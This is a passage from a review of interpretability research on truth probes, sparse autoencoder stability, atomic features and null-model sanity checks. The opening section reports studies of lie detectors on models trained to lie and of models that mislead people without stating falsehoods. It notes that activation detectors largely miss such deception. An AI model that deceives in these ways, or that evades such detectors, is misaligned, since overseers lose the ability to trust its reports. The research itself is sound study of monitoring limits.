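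Layer depth cannot be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the paper found good transfer across simple logical changes but weaker transfer to general-knowledge questions. In their own tests, probes did worse when checking a statement took several steps, as with "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that a premise placed before a statement can shift the probe's reading, so a probe may partly measure whether the statement follows from the text before it.

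The best recent results are much stronger than those of 2023. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction to activations from Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations together with their negations. Applied unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, the direction separated true from false in new statements with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. In all 12 testable cases, negating a claim lowered the reading if the model accepted the claim and raised it if the model rejected it. The direction worked less well as an alarm, typically identifying only half of the positive examples when false positives were limited to 1 percent.

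*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconcile the successes with the failures. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and fiction. They failed almost completely (AUROC about 0.55) when the model changed its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the data together worked in every case. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that the specialised probes had missed the general one.

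Their data may also fit a layer with no general truth feature, for the same reason that the red-triangle probe succeeds. Suppose the layer stores the truth of factual statements in one number and honesty towards users in another, and each number is zero when the other applies. A probe trained on one kind of example fails on the other, but a probe trained on both kinds adds the two numbers and works on both. The steering results also suggest this explanation, since the specialised directions made Llama more confident in correct answers, while the general one slightly lowered its performance. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the general direction may play no causal part in truthful answers.

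A probe that separates true statements from false ones may also fail to track what a model believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that truth probes trained on plain statements transferred well to a chat format, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 for two models, but warns that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models that were trained to lie and whose written reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs. Detectors that read activations had worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie, but they were much less accurate on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning did best, at 82 percent, partly because the selection of models favoured beliefs visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about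 what a model believes.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false. For example, a person who has owned a car for one day can mislead a buyer by truthfully saying that it has never broken down on them.

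## Testing whether the same feature comes back

A probe tests for a property that someone chose in advance, so even a very accurate probe cannot show that a network has a separate unit for that property. To support the claim that a feature is a recurring unit, researchers repeat a search that has no chosen target, such as training a sparse autoencoder, and check whether it finds the same features. The autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, which has nothing to do with the network under study. If a latent labelled "deception" appears with one seed but not with another, its appearance depends partly on those starting weights.

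### Matching two dictionaries

The simplest test is to train two autoencoders on the same activations with different seeds and count how many latents in one dictionary have a counterpart in the other. Latents have no fixed order, so researchers compare their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most count a pair as a match at 0.7 or above. They can repeat the comparison with dictionaries of other sizes or with other training texts.

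A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match among 131,072 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would typically reach only about 0.07. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two latents the same, because it allows an angle of 46 degrees. Suppose one dictionary has an "animal" latent at (1, 0) and a "dog" latent at (0, 1), while the other has a merged latent at (0.71, 0.71). The merged latent has a similarity of 0.71 with both, so it could count as a match for either, even though the "animal" and "dog" latents are orthogonal.

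Some researchers match each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can have the same match. Others use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. With one-to-one pairing, the merged latent could match "animal" or "dog" but not both.

Researchers can also measure activation overlap by running the same texts through both autoencoders and correlating how strongly a latent from each one activates. This can show that two latents with similar directions respond to different texts. It also works for latents from two different networks, whose directions lie in different spaces and so cannot be compared by cosine similarity.

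### Repeating the search with another seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the seeds differing. Each latent has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another that gives its direction. A latent counted as shared only if both sets matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 30 percent of latents met this standard in autoencoders with 132,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, as did 42 percent in autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a small research model. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

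A latent with a convincing label did not always come back. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use this description to predict fairly well which texts would activate it. But the latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared latents still had better descriptions on average. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

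A latent in one autoencoder may lack a counterpart in another because the second autoencoder did not learn the feature at all or because it divided the same part of the space differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent from one run reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75 percent. If every latent had the same 75 percent chance of reappearing, almost none would have reappeared in 95 percent of the runs, but about half did (52 percent in one of the study's comparisons and 45 percent in another). Roughly a tenth reappeared in 5 percent of the runs or fewer, so a single figure for a whole dictionary does not show how much its latents differ.

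Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage, both to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions when it ran on those activations. The automatic labels also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 percent, respectively. A typical unstable latent responded to words that start with "Tro", and a typical stable one to phrases such as "mentioned earlier".

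Individual unstable latents seldom came back, but as a group they occupied the same region in different runs. They spanned fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable latents, and the main dimensions they spanned in one run closely fitted the unstable latents of other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They built activations, each a list of 32 numbers, from 100 known features. They gave 80 of the features unrelated directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 with nearly every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe the same plane almost equally well, just as Spearman's and Thurstone's axes described the same test scores, and each seed leads to a different set.

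The 20 features were real, because the researchers had put them there, so a latent's failure to come back does not prove that there was nothing to find. But a latent that fails to come back deserves little trust, as does any name attached to it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

Training dozens of autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single run. They used Pythia 70M, whose activations have 512 numbers, and dictionaries of 8,192 latents. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in each of two further runs. About 64 percent of latents were stable with 64 active at once, about 56 percent with 128, and only 3.4 percent with 256. At that last setting, 69 percent of the latents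 never activated, but even among those in regular use, only about 16 percent were stable.

The best single predictor of whether a latent came back was crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents came back more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where each direction goes. A latent in a crowded region might reach the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so the researchers also checked activation overlap. At the two lower settings, the activation strengths of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the next-best candidates, so the matches seem to be genuine. These results do not conflict with the example of the plane, which explains why some latents fail to come back.

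If a feature recurs across seeds, the data and the training objective together determine it, but it may still be wrong. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, for example, 81 percent of latents were stable in autoencoders with an L1 penalty, compared with 52 percent in autoencoders that fix the number of active latents at a similar level. But the L1 autoencoders accounted for less of the variance in the activations, 83 percent against 89 percent. An L1 penalty also favours merging two features that always occur together, and it would do so with every seed.

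### Feature splitting and stitching

Enlarging the dictionary often causes feature splitting, in which narrower latents replace a broader one, such as a latent for base64. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* describes a latent for the word "talk" in a GPT-2 dictionary of 24,576 latents. In a dictionary twice that size, seven latents replace it, including one for "talk" as a noun, one for "talk" at the start of a sentence and one for phrases like "let's talk about". If splitting went on forever, any stopping point researchers chose would be arbitrary.

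In a longer paper from the same project, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary could be the definitive one. Such a dictionary would have to be unique, complete and atomic (its items do not break down into simpler ones).

To test completeness, they invented a procedure called stitching, which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They began with GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents:

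1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity was below 0.7, they called the latent novel and added it to the smaller dictionary. There were 657 of these, and adding them all cut the error in the rebuilt activations by almost 10 percent.
3. If the similarity was higher, adding the latent usually made the error worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information. A text with French at strength 2, for example, would get 2 from the old latent and another 2 from the new one. The researchers therefore swapped such latents in groups, removing the old ones as they put in the new.

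One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's. Leask and colleagues repeated the steps to move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. Each larger dictionary captured something that the one before it had missed, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. This does not rule out a complete dictionary at some larger size, and they acknowledge that they did not study the very large dictionaries that some laboratories have trained.

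Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations. To test this, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It learned to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 items, called meta-latents.

Bart and colleagues' best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. They list the meta-latents that rebuild its direction, with their strengths: science and scientists (0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomical terms (0.25), German names and words (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20), and words that start with a capital E (0.19). In a broader test, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from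 guessing.

The decomposition is far from exact. If the six Einstein directions have length one and are at right angles, they account for only 37 percent of the latent's squared length. Across the whole dictionary, the meta-latents explained 55 percent of the variance. Even an exact decomposition would not show that GPT-2 assembles Einstein from these parts, because any direction can be written as a sum of others in many ways. An informal steering test on three cities provides better evidence. Bart and colleagues found meta-latents that shifted GPT-2 towards French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, but the model still placed the city in Japan. So at least some of the parts can affect the output separately.

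Bart and colleagues suggest that an Einstein latent would contain such parts because mentions of Einstein always involve physics and Germany, so the sparsest solution is a single latent that adds everything at once. They do not claim that the meta-latents are the true atoms, and would not be surprised if ordinary latents from a dictionary of the same size were just as atomic.

### The case for atomic features

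A network could still have a definitive set of features even if the dictionaries so far have failed to isolate it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis and work out what researchers should then see in dictionaries of different sizes. Their postulate is that, for every text x, the activation is exactly

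f(x) = Az(x)

Here A contains M fixed directions, and z(x) lists their strengths, which are never negative. At most K of the strengths are above zero for any one text. Combinations of up to 2K directions must also not come close to cancelling out.

This last condition makes it possible to recover the strengths from the activation. If two different lists of K strengths gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K directions that sums to zero, which the condition rules out. A dictionary with one latent for each kind of coloured shape can violate the condition, because a red circle and a blue square may add up to the same activation as a red square and a blue circle.

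The uniqueness theorem compares the postulated dictionary with every other well-behaved dictionary that rebuilds all the activations exactly. None of these can do so with fewer than K active items per text. A dictionary with fewer items in total must sometimes use at least 2K at once. A dictionary that matches the postulated one in both total items and active items per text is the same dictionary, perhaps in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the features in this dictionary atomic.

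The theorem requires every combination of K features to occur, with strengths that vary freely, so it does not contradict cases in which two descriptions fit equally well. If every picture of a red circle has "red" and "circle" at equal strength, a single "red circle" direction describes it exactly. Once some pictures have "red" at 1 and "circle" at 3, that direction no longer fits, and each new ratio would need its own latent. Real texts surely do not contain every combination of thousands of features, and real autoencoders always leave some error, so the theorem describes an ideal case. It also assumes that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues admit that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the hypothesis behind it.

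Their recovery principle connects the ideal case to real dictionaries, which are too small and only approximate. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms rarer than the m-th most common. A dictionary of m latents, with the right number active at once and an error close to the lowest possible, recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

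where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass. The common ones come first, and once a dictionary is large enough to recover them, larger ones do too.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented word. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might call the pair a "sidewalktree". But to mention a tree on its own, this person would need another word meaning "without the sidewalk", and would be no better off than with "tree" and "sidewalk". The argument fails if the two always occur together, so the theorem excludes that case. The guarantee is also modest. If the i-th most common atom has a share proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and with C = 1 a dictionary of 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only the 100 most common atoms. In the researchers' simulations,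 autoencoders recovered many more.

The theory leads to three predictions:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should persist in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents for the atoms common in both.
- Large enough dictionaries should recover general features and their special cases together, such as "animal" and "dog".

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly for search. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of directions for Gemini and 69 percent for Nemotron had a match in each of the five larger sizes. Matching by activation overlap instead gave 60 and 66 percent. More common latents were more likely to persist, as predicted.

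The test of the second prediction used dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 percent of the latents in one dictionary had a match in another. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which activations vary most, at most 15 percent of the directions matched, and the median was 1 percent.

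This comparison is more useful for the second prediction than for the first. Principal component analysis would pass the persistence test perfectly, because its first 500 directions are the same whether one keeps 500 or 5,000, so persistence across sizes does not prove that features are atoms. Principal components are a weak baseline when the texts change, because directions with similar variance can rotate a long way after a small change in the data.

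The third prediction is the most distinctive because it implies that splitting can reverse. If a dictionary has room for only one latent about pets, that latent will respond to all pets. With room for two, the best choice is one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", and the general latent disappears. With room for three, "pet", "dog" and "cat" can each have their own latent, so the general one can return. Peng and colleagues found this pattern with words that start with "a". The table shows the percentage of words with each beginning that activated the most general "a" latent.

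| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

The medium-sized dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and its general latent mostly missed those words. The largest dictionary had both the separate latents and a general one. Across word beginnings, cities and biological species, recovery at every level of the hierarchy was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. But the dip at medium sizes disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could have as many latents active at once as the largest. Splitting may therefore result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents rather than from the dictionary's size.

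Peng and colleagues call latents that combine several atoms molecules. On this view, the Einstein latent is a molecule that a larger dictionary with enough active latents would split into atoms. They used the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so this analysis cannot rule out that those latents break down further. The angles between latents for different two-letter beginnings provide more independent support. If each of these latents still contained some of the general "a" direction, their directions would overlap. Their median similarity fell from 0.14 with 32,768 latents to 0.01 with 131,072.

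Other results are less favourable. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested several kinds of autoencoder on images. They found a basis for sensible hierarchies, but absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, systematically weakened them. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether the latents in a single dictionary add up. If latents stand for separate properties, those active for "shovel" should stay active for "yellow shovel". With as many as five adjectives before each noun, they found a substantial mismatch between the changes in active latents and human judgements of how much the concept had changed. This could mean that the latents are not atoms, or that the network itself represents a noun differently after an adjective.

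### Why the studies disagree

Someone who had read only one of these studies could come away thinking that nearly all latents come back, or almost none.

| Study | Network and dictionary | What counts as coming back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, various sizes, L1 penalty | A match in another dictionary of the same size | 94% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models, 4,096 latents, 32 active | A match in each of five larger dictionaries | 69–73% |
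| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents, 64 active | A match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 45–52% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 latents | A match on both sets of weights in one other run | 30% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 latents, with 64, 128 or 256 active | A match in both of two other runs | 64%, 56% or 3% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the matching rules. For a comparison between two runs, the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia 160M is comparable to the GPT-2 average of 75 percent. The 52 percent on GPT-2 counts only latents that reappeared in nearly every run. Paulo and Belrose also required agreement on two sets of weights, whereas the GPT-2 study compared only directions.

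The share of latents that match also depends on which dictionary the comparison starts from. About 70 percent of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 may persist in one of 131,072, but under one-to-one matching at most about 3 percent of the larger dictionary's latents can have a partner in the smaller one. The persistence that Peng and colleagues report therefore does not contradict the novel latents that Leask and colleagues found.

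The type of autoencoder probably explains much of the 94 percent. Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which also gave the most stable latents on GPT-2 in the later study. Paulo and Belrose found the same advantage. Among autoencoders that fix the number of active latents, stability falls as that number rises. On GPT-2 it fell from 62 percent with 32 active latents to 50 percent with 80. The collapse on Pythia 70M came at an extreme setting, with 256 latents active at once for a layer of 512 dimensions. The dictionaries of 4,096 latents on embedding models had only about 1 percent as many active latents as dimensions.

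These results seem to conflict with Peng and colleagues' advice to allow enough active latents. Both could be right if the best number lies in between. An autoencoder with too few active latents has to combine features, while one with too many has spare latents that each seed may use differently. Nobody knows the right number for a real network, and a researcher who chose the most stable setting might choose one that merges features the same way in every seed.

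Longer training makes more latents stable, up to a point. Among the Pythia 70M latents that were clearly either stable or unstable, 15 percent were stable after 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) and 76 percent after a billion. On GPT-2, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. But training length cannot explain the widest gap in the table. Leask and colleagues trained for only 300 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose's Pythia 160M dictionaries, which shared only 42 percent of their latents, were trained on 8 billion.

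The effect of the kind of network is the hardest to separate from the others. Peng and colleagues studied one summary of each text, while the other studies used activations for individual tokens. Even within GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 22 percent in an early layer to 3 percent in a late one. No one has yet applied all the matching rules to the same set of networks, so the figures in the table can't be used to rank the networks by how real their features are.

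All the comparisons between seeds that report the order of the training data used the same order for each autoencoder. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes latents easier to match. A reasonable test of a particular latent would vary the data order, seed and dictionary size together, and report activation overlap as well as similarity of direction.

### The same feature in different networks

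All these tests repeat the search within one network. A feature that also turns up in separately trained networks would be less likely to be an accident of one of them. Chris Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that similar features form across networks, an idea known as the universality hypothesis. Their evidence came mainly from image models, where several architectures have units that detect edges and curves.

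Comparing two networks neuron by neuron can make them look less alike than they are, as Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Suppose two networks store the same features, with two in each neuron. One network pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. The best-matching neurons share only one feature, so their correlation is 0.5 if the features are uncorrelated and equally strong. If one network instead gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes n features equally in each neuron, the correlation is 1/√n.

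Longon and colleagues tested this on pairs of small networks trained on 64 known features. The networks arranged the features differently, and almost none of their neurons had a close match. Replacing the neurons with autoencoder latents raised the agreement sharply in networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it in networks with 8, perhaps because the two smaller networks had learned different features. The researchers also found that latents raised the agreement between image networks that differed only in their random seeds, and between image networks and recordings of human brain activity.

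Peng and colleagues compared their two embedding models by activation overlap. Of the 131,072 latents in each dictionary, about 11,000 (8 percent) had a partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 percent) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch, a flowering plant. Two dictionaries are unlikely to agree on such specific topics by accident.

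Some researchers attribute this kind of agreement to the structure of the world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Lim and colleagues cite a later reassessment by Gröger and colleagues, in which most of the apparent convergence in overall measures disappeared after calibration, though the networks still tended to place the same inputs close together.

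Shared data and architecture could produce the same agreement. Large language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and most have similar designs. Peng and colleagues also trained both dictionaries on the same texts. If those texts include many articles about milkvetch, any method that sorts texts by topic might give the plant a latent. Their tests with and without Wikipedia do not rule this out, because they changed the autoencoder's training texts but not the embedding model. Edges and curves are efficient ways to describe almost any photograph, so their recurrence is little evidence that networks would agree on deception.

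A stronger test would compare networks that differ in both architecture and training data. It would also include untrained networks, to measure how much agreement comes from the texts alone. Even then, agreement could come from what people write about the world rather than from the world itself. For example, two language models trained on magazines would probably both learn to connect "Scorpio" with jealousy. A latent for the Scorpio personality might then appear in both models with every seed, even though being born in November does not make people jealous.

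## Comparing with random networks and random dictionaries

A latent that appears with every random seed may still reflect the texts or the network's architecture rather than anything the network learned. To check, researchers run the same analysis on a null model, a comparison system known to lack the structure in question. If a probe for deception is as accurate on a network with random weights as on the trained one, its accuracy is not evidence that training gave the network a representation of deception.

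### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the usual analysis of the time, they found places in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Unrelated latents in a large dictionary can pass a test by chance in the same way.

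*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation although the system is known to contain no relevant mechanism. It lists cases from probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods, and adds one of its own. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

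The correlations are easier to dismiss than the probe's result, because the researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests and do not expect the correlations to remain significant with one. The probe worked on sentences it had not seen, which was possible because a random network still gives each word its own vector. If "excellent" happens to get (0.6, 0.8) and "awful" gets (−0.8, 0.6), a probe that takes the dot product with (1.4, 0.2) returns 1 for the first word and −1 for the second. Random layers and averaging blur these values without erasing them. The probe does detect sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had computed it.

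The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the seed or the data, or passes by chance because nobody corrected for the number of tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, as when a researcher looks for one direction and the network uses a circle.
- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit equally well, like the attribute and object descriptions of the same coloured shapes.
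- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** a researcher shows that a probe can read a property and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null models expose much of the mismatch. Neither solves non-identifiability, which is the deepest problem according to the paper. A trained network can beat every null model even when two incompatible explanations of it fit equally well.

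### A test against randomised networks

The paper proposes a simple test. A researcher runs the analysis on the trained network, repeats it on B randomised copies, and counts the copies that score at least as high as the trained network. If there are b of them, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, of which three do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random copies for each. On sentiment, probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. They did not differ significantly from probes on the random copies at any layer, although the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. On parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed above the null, and by a much smaller margin than over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

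The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. This time the researchers kept the model's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the end of the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. The model therefore encodes location beyond what its embeddings contain, but the embeddings account for much of the raw score. Because the embeddings were also trained, this comparison can't test whether the model learned location, though it does show where the model stores it.

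According to the paper, no dead salmons can remain if the null model has fully random weights. This goes too far, because a random network still passes a test at the 5 percent level one time in twenty. If each of BERT's 12 layers were tested and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false pass would be 46 percent. Correcting for 12 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.004. A researcher would need at least 239 random copies of the network to reach that threshold, since the smallest possible p-value with 100 copies is 0.0099.

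### Choosing the comparison

Each null model removes something different, so a result can beat one and fail against another.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Does the score exceed chance at all? |
| All weights randomised | Does the result depend on training? |
| One block of layers re-initialised | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on particular neurons or axes? |
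| Early training checkpoint | Did the structure appear only later in training? |
| Dictionary with frozen random parts | Does the score depend on learning those parts? |
| Synthetic data with known features | Does the method find features that are there? |

A random rotation of the activations cannot test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and get the same score. It can test claims about single neurons, or about how later layers use the activations. Synthetic data with known features is the opposite of a null model, since it reveals the features a method misses rather than its false alarms.

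Randomising all of a model's weights leaves in place its architecture, the way it splits text into tokens, and the fitted readout. These three can produce good predictions without any learning in the model. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study that uses language models to predict human brain responses, describes its random-weight models as a "matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with them shows whether training adds anything beyond those three components.

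*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tests whether signals from inside vision networks give a probe information that the networks' outputs do not. The real signals beat random noise with every seed in three of four groups of experiments, but they did not beat the same signals shuffled among the images in any of the four. Shuffling keeps the overall pattern of the numbers but destroys their connection to particular images, so the advantage over noise probably came from the pattern. A researcher who had compared the signals only with noise would have reported that they added information.

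Some explanations do depend on what a model learned. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains an image classifier's decisions by how much each part of the picture contributed. When the researchers re-initialised the vectors that represent each class, the correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 to 0, and accuracy on pictures of birds fell from 92 to 1.5 percent. This dependence is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can depend on the learned weights and still be wrong.

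### Sparse autoencoders on randomised language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of comparison to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on several versions of each of a range of Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions included the ordinary trained model, the model before any training, and two in which they replaced the learned weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these two kept the learned word embeddings, and the other replaced them too. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that the same word had no consistent representation even at the input.

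Heap and colleagues then measured how well automatic descriptions fitted 100 latents from each autoencoder. Given only a latent's description, a language model had to predict whether the marked words in a set of examples activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider for small models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of models trained on chess, in which autoencoders did clearly better on trained networks than on random ones.

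The individual latents explain the high scores. In one randomised model, a latent at layer 20 responded to "Stark" in the town name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the name Tony Stark. According to the automatic description, it stood for people or entities with authority over something. Someone who knew only the description might have concluded that the randomised model had a concept of authority.

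Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that responds only to "Stark" and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones, because most of their latents responded to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that both responded to many different tokens and had accurate descriptions.

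The latents of a random network therefore do have meaning, since they correctly pick out words, which survive random layers as they do in the film-review example. Heap and colleagues' result counts against using an average description score as evidence of learned concepts, because a dictionary of single words can score just as well. They do not rule out that autoencoders find more in trained models.

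### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network unchanged and randomised parts of the dictionary. They first used synthetic data to test whether autoencoders find features known to be present. They created 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and level of sparsity.

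In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation, recovered 99.9 percent of the features. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. With BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents, just 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the more realistic version, some features appeared in 6 percent of samples and others in about three per million. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. The autoencoders found the common features and missed the rare ones, as Peng and colleagues' recovery principle would predict.

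Like Plascencia's experiments, this shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations without containing the right features. It is weaker evidence about how many features autoencoders miss in real models. Korznikov and colleagues expect real data to be harder, because real features are correlated. But their synthetic data may have had unusually many features active at once. It had 20 percent as many active features as dimensions, compared with 7 percent for a typical dictionary in their tests on a real model (160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions).

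Korznikov and colleagues ran those tests on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They trained three restricted versions. One had a frozen random decoder (the weights that hold the latents' directions), and another had a frozen random encoder (the weights that determine when each latent is active). In the third, called "soft-frozen", each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

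The researchers compared these with fully trained dictionaries on standard measures. For interpretability, a language model used a latent's description to predict which of 100 texts activated it. For sparse probing, a probe had to detect a concept, such as a profession or a language, from the single most relevant latent. For causal editing, the researchers swapped latents between cities such as Paris and Tokyo. A successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

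The best restricted version for each measure scored 0.87 on interpretability (0.90 for the fully trained dictionary), 0.69 on sparse probing (0.72), and 0.73 on causal editing (0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures cannot establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. However, the restricted version that did best on probing was not the one that did best on editing. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries, with a range where the researchers drew the random directions in two ways.

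| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43–0.57 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.55–0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.11–0.48 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.40–0.64 |

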